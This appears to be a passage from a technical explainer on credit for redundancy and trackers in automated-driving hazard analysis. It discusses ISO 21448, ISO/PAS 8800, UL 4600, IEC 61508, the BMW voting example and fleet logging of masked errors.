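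ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022, due for revision since October 2025), covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for example because a detector performs poorly in fog. Under its definitions, a component's insufficient output contributes to hazardous behaviour either by itself or in combination with insufficient outputs of other components. Depending on the architecture, engineers classify the underlying weakness as a single-point or a multiple-point insufficiency. A lidar detector that misses black cars has a single-point insufficiency if only lidar can trigger braking, and a multiple-point one if the camera can too. The classification shows that masking exists, but not how much credit it deserves.

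ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds rules for AI components. According to Hawkins's summary, developers have to define architectural or development measures that reduce the risk from AI errors, and argue that those measures are effective. Naming a tracker as such a measure is therefore not enough. Developers also have to report when the component meets its requirements in only part of its operating conditions. Werling and colleagues object that the document assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component. Credit for masking arises in that translation. The document has been due for revision since February 2026.

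UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of architecture to the developer. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, comes closest to giving a number. Its common-cause factor, $\beta$, is the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. It is nearly equivalent to the correlation coefficient, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a second, equal channel can be credited with reducing failures by at most roughly tenfold. The hardware checklist in the standard's guidance gives a $\beta$ of 1 to 10 percent for sensors. Engineers cannot assume that these values apply to neural networks, since the small image networks described earlier had correlations around 0.6, which would correspond to a $\beta$ of roughly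 60 percent. Werling and colleagues point out that such factors are hard to estimate from rare failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists redundancy, ensembles and diversity among the measures for AI and has an annex on applying IEC 61508.

In aviation, common-mode analysis checks each AND gate in the fault tree for a design error, manufacturing fault, maintenance mistake or other shared influence that could trigger all the inputs at once. With learned channels, analysts also have to check the training data, labels and list of object classes. Analysts conventionally leave software errors out of aviation fault trees and rely on rigorous development instead. Pai, however, gives the learned component a failure probability, arguing that developers can estimate how often a fixed model is wrong on the inputs it will meet.

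### The BMW voting example

Werling and colleagues' framework for BMW's traffic-jam system credits redundancy with fewer missed obstacles but grants no credit for less rigorous development. In their main example, the vehicle ahead swerves round another that has stopped partly in the lane. The numbers are illustrative. The scene occurs once in 50 hours. If the system never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision and one collision in ten would be fatal. The budget for this scene is one fatal collision in a billion hours, so the highest acceptable probability that the system fails to react is

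$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or once in 2 million encounters. Nobody can stage that many, which is why the design uses the two-out-of-three vote described earlier.

The example assumes 1,000 staged encounters in which the channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times, the same counts as in the pedestrian illustration. The miss probabilities should therefore again be about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, but the paper gives them as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. With those values, a vote among independent channels would miss one obstacle in 9 million and meet the requirement, but with the correct values it would miss about one in 90,000, which is 22 times the allowed rate. The tenfold error in the inputs becomes a hundredfold error in the credit because the vote multiplies two probabilities.

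In the framework, this calculation is only a first estimate. The team then models how the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle depends on conditions such as the car's speed and the obstacle's angle, and simulates many encounters. In the example, the simulated risk of this one scene exceeds the limit for the entire system. Much of the risk comes from the delay added when each channel filters out brief false detections. Removing the filter would cause too much false braking, so the solution is to limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane.

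The requirement for this scene has level ASIL B. Redundancy also stops a software fault in one channel from affecting the car, but Werling and colleagues reject using this to justify a lower level in each channel. Each channel would then have to meet the original requirement alone, and a channel that sometimes misses obstacles can't. Every channel therefore keeps ASIL B. They regard this as a limitation of ISO 26262 and suggest that a revised edition could permit a numerical analysis of how software faults and missed detections combine.

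*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) takes a more favourable view of decomposition. It cites earlier work in which a vehicle checks while running that its redundant subsystems are independent and diverse, so that each can have a lower ASIL. Such a check can confirm that two signals come from different sensors, but not that two networks won't make the same rare mistake.

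The strict rule is sensible for learned channels because the vote already needs all three to mask ordinary misses. If a software fault silences the best channel, both others have to detect the obstacle, and the vote misses about 5 in 1,000 obstacles, about 450 times as many as with three working channels. A team that also used this redundancy to justify less rigorous software would be claiming credit for it twice.

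### One worksheet row for the stopped car

A more complete worksheet would add columns for conditions, evidence, shared causes and remaining risk. The example below uses the lidar detector from the stopped-car case, which runs at ten frames a second, and a tracker that drops a car after nine consecutive misses. The test results are invented. The row for the deviation "detector does not report a stopped car in the vehicle's lane" has three entries because the credit for masking depends on how long the miss lasts and what else can detect the car.

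| | Brief miss, tracker | Persistent miss, tracker | Persistent miss, camera channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of miss | One to eight frames | Nine frames or more, or the whole approach | Nine frames or more, or the whole approach |
| Unmasked effect | Braking stops for up to 0.8 seconds, and 0.48 can be enough for a collision | Vehicle stops braking or never starts | Vehicle stops braking or never starts |
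| Claimed masking | Tracker coasts | None | Camera channel can trigger braking alone |
| Conditions | Confirmed track, ten frames a second | – | Daylight, clean lens |
| Evidence | Tests that delete up to eight frames in the released software | 30 long misses in 30,000 approaches | Camera detected the car in all 30 cases |
| Shared causes | The cause of one miss may produce the next | The same car stays in view | Labels, training data, class list, occlusion |
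| Credit | Full | None | Tenfold |
| Remaining risk | Misses before the tracker confirms the car | About 1 approach in 1,000 | Below about 1 approach in 10,000 |

Full credit for masking brief misses does not justify allowing an unlimited number of them. The tracker gets no credit for runs of nine or more misses. Its protection depends on the share of approaches that contain such a run, so the requirement on the detector should limit that share.

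The team bases the camera's credit on the count of joint misses. Finding none in 30,000 approaches puts their rate below about 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, provided that the test approaches resemble those in use. With a stopped car every 500 metres, there could still be a collision every 5,000 kilometres, so the team cannot close the row without more evidence, a better detector or tighter limits on where the vehicle drives. An analyst who instead gave the camera a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and put both channels under an AND gate would calculate a collision every 500,000 kilometres, a hundredfold difference that comes entirely from assuming that the channels miss independently.

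The camera's entry in the worksheet is valid only if the vehicle brakes when either channel reports a car. That rule also lets through more false detections, so the worksheet needs a row for unnecessary braking that lists the rule as a cause instead of a mitigation.

The conditions column is the hardest to fill in. *CUBICS* (2026) divides the intended operating conditions into situations and estimates a failure probability for each. Three yes-or-no factors, such as rain, high wind and darkness, give eight situations. A worksheet could then credit the camera by day but not at night. The method treats the failure probability within a situation as constant, so it does not capture a higher chance of failure on an unusual car in good light.

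Engineers also have to test conditions in combination. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects an obstacle. Changing one factor at a time, with 100 runs, showed no clear effect of the obstacle's angle. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors, with 96 runs, showed the effect, because the angle mattered only at higher speed in the simulation.

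### Double counting, borrowed labels and retraining

A hazard analysis can easily credit a tracker twice because the credit can enter through the safety threshold, the relaxed requirement, the measurement or the fault tree. For example, a team measures misses in the final object list and finds a hazardous miss in 1 of every 1,000 approaches. An analyst then reduces the figure to 1 in 100,000 because the tracker bridges 99 percent of misses. But the measured misses are the ones that the tracker did not bridge, so the correct figure is still 1 in 1,000. Recording where in the processing chain the team measured each rate would prevent this mistake. The same problem arises when the lidar and camera channels share one tracker but the fault tree contains a separate tracker for each, because one wrongly deleted track removes the car from both channels.

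A camera network trained on the lidar detector's labels shares that detector's blind spots (see the discussion of common causes). If the lidar detector also labelled the test recordings, the evidence column shows no lidar misses, including those the camera shares, so the credit claimed for masking looks fully justified.

Having people correct the labels helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about generative models that write and test software, points out that people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. The same is true of annotators who start from the lidar detector's boxes, so a team needs at least some recordings that people have labelled from scratch.

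*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also treats independence as a property of a pair of networks, and measures it with a ratio much like the constant $c$ in Mobileye's argument. Retraining either network creates a new pair, and the old ratio is not evidence of how independent the new pair is.

Retraining can also invalidate the credit claimed for a tracker, even when the detector's score improves. Suppose the old version missed 5 percent of frames, independently of one another. The new version misses only 2 percent, but its misses cluster as in the earlier 80 percent example. Nine misses in a row are now more than a billion times as likely. A team that compares only the miss rates would release the new version as an improvement.

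### Logging errors that the system masked

The hidden loss of redundancy that Avizienis and colleagues warned of corresponds to a latent fault in hardware engineering. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes this as a fault that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not notice within a set interval. It is harmless alone but can become dangerous in combination with another fault. BMW's design assumes that monitoring detects failed components and hands control to the driver or stops the car. If the monitoring failed to detect a degraded channel, the system could lose most of the protection that the vote provides.

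As an example of monitoring in operation, Werling and colleagues describe a team that analyses every emergency stop manoeuvre across the customer fleet around the clock and can shut down the function on road sections where these events cluster. This catches errors that change what the car does, but it misses masked errors, which the software has to record separately.

A tracker can log the length of every gap it bridges, along with the distance, conditions and software version. The distribution of gap lengths gives an early warning. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 gaps of at least three frames in a month and 1,250 of at least six. If each gap has the same chance of continuing for another frame, that chance is one half, and about 156 gaps should last at least nine frames. If the log contains 400, misses on some objects are much more persistent than on the rest, and the team should look at those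 recordings first. An increase in gaps of six to eight frames would also show, before the tracker loses more cars, that the margin is shrinking.

In a voting system, every two-to-one vote is worth recording, since at least one channel was wrong. People have to review a sample of these votes because the majority may have been wrong. When all channels miss the same object, they don't disagree, so engineers need other evidence to find the error. For example, if the detector first reports a stopped car at 20 metres, engineers can check the recording to see whether the car was already visible at 50. An object that no channel ever reported is discovered only through a person, an additional sensor or a collision.

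ISO 21448 has a clause on observing the system in operation and resolving the issues that emerge, and masking claims can be checked as part of that process. For the stopped car, the claim that both channels miss fewer than 1 car in 10,000 can become a safety performance indicator under UL 4600. A team should re-examine the credit whenever it retrains a network, changes the tracker's settings or the frame rate, or extends the service to a new area. If the logs show that the claim is false, the team has to withdraw the credit and either tighten the requirement on the detector or stop operating in the affected conditions.
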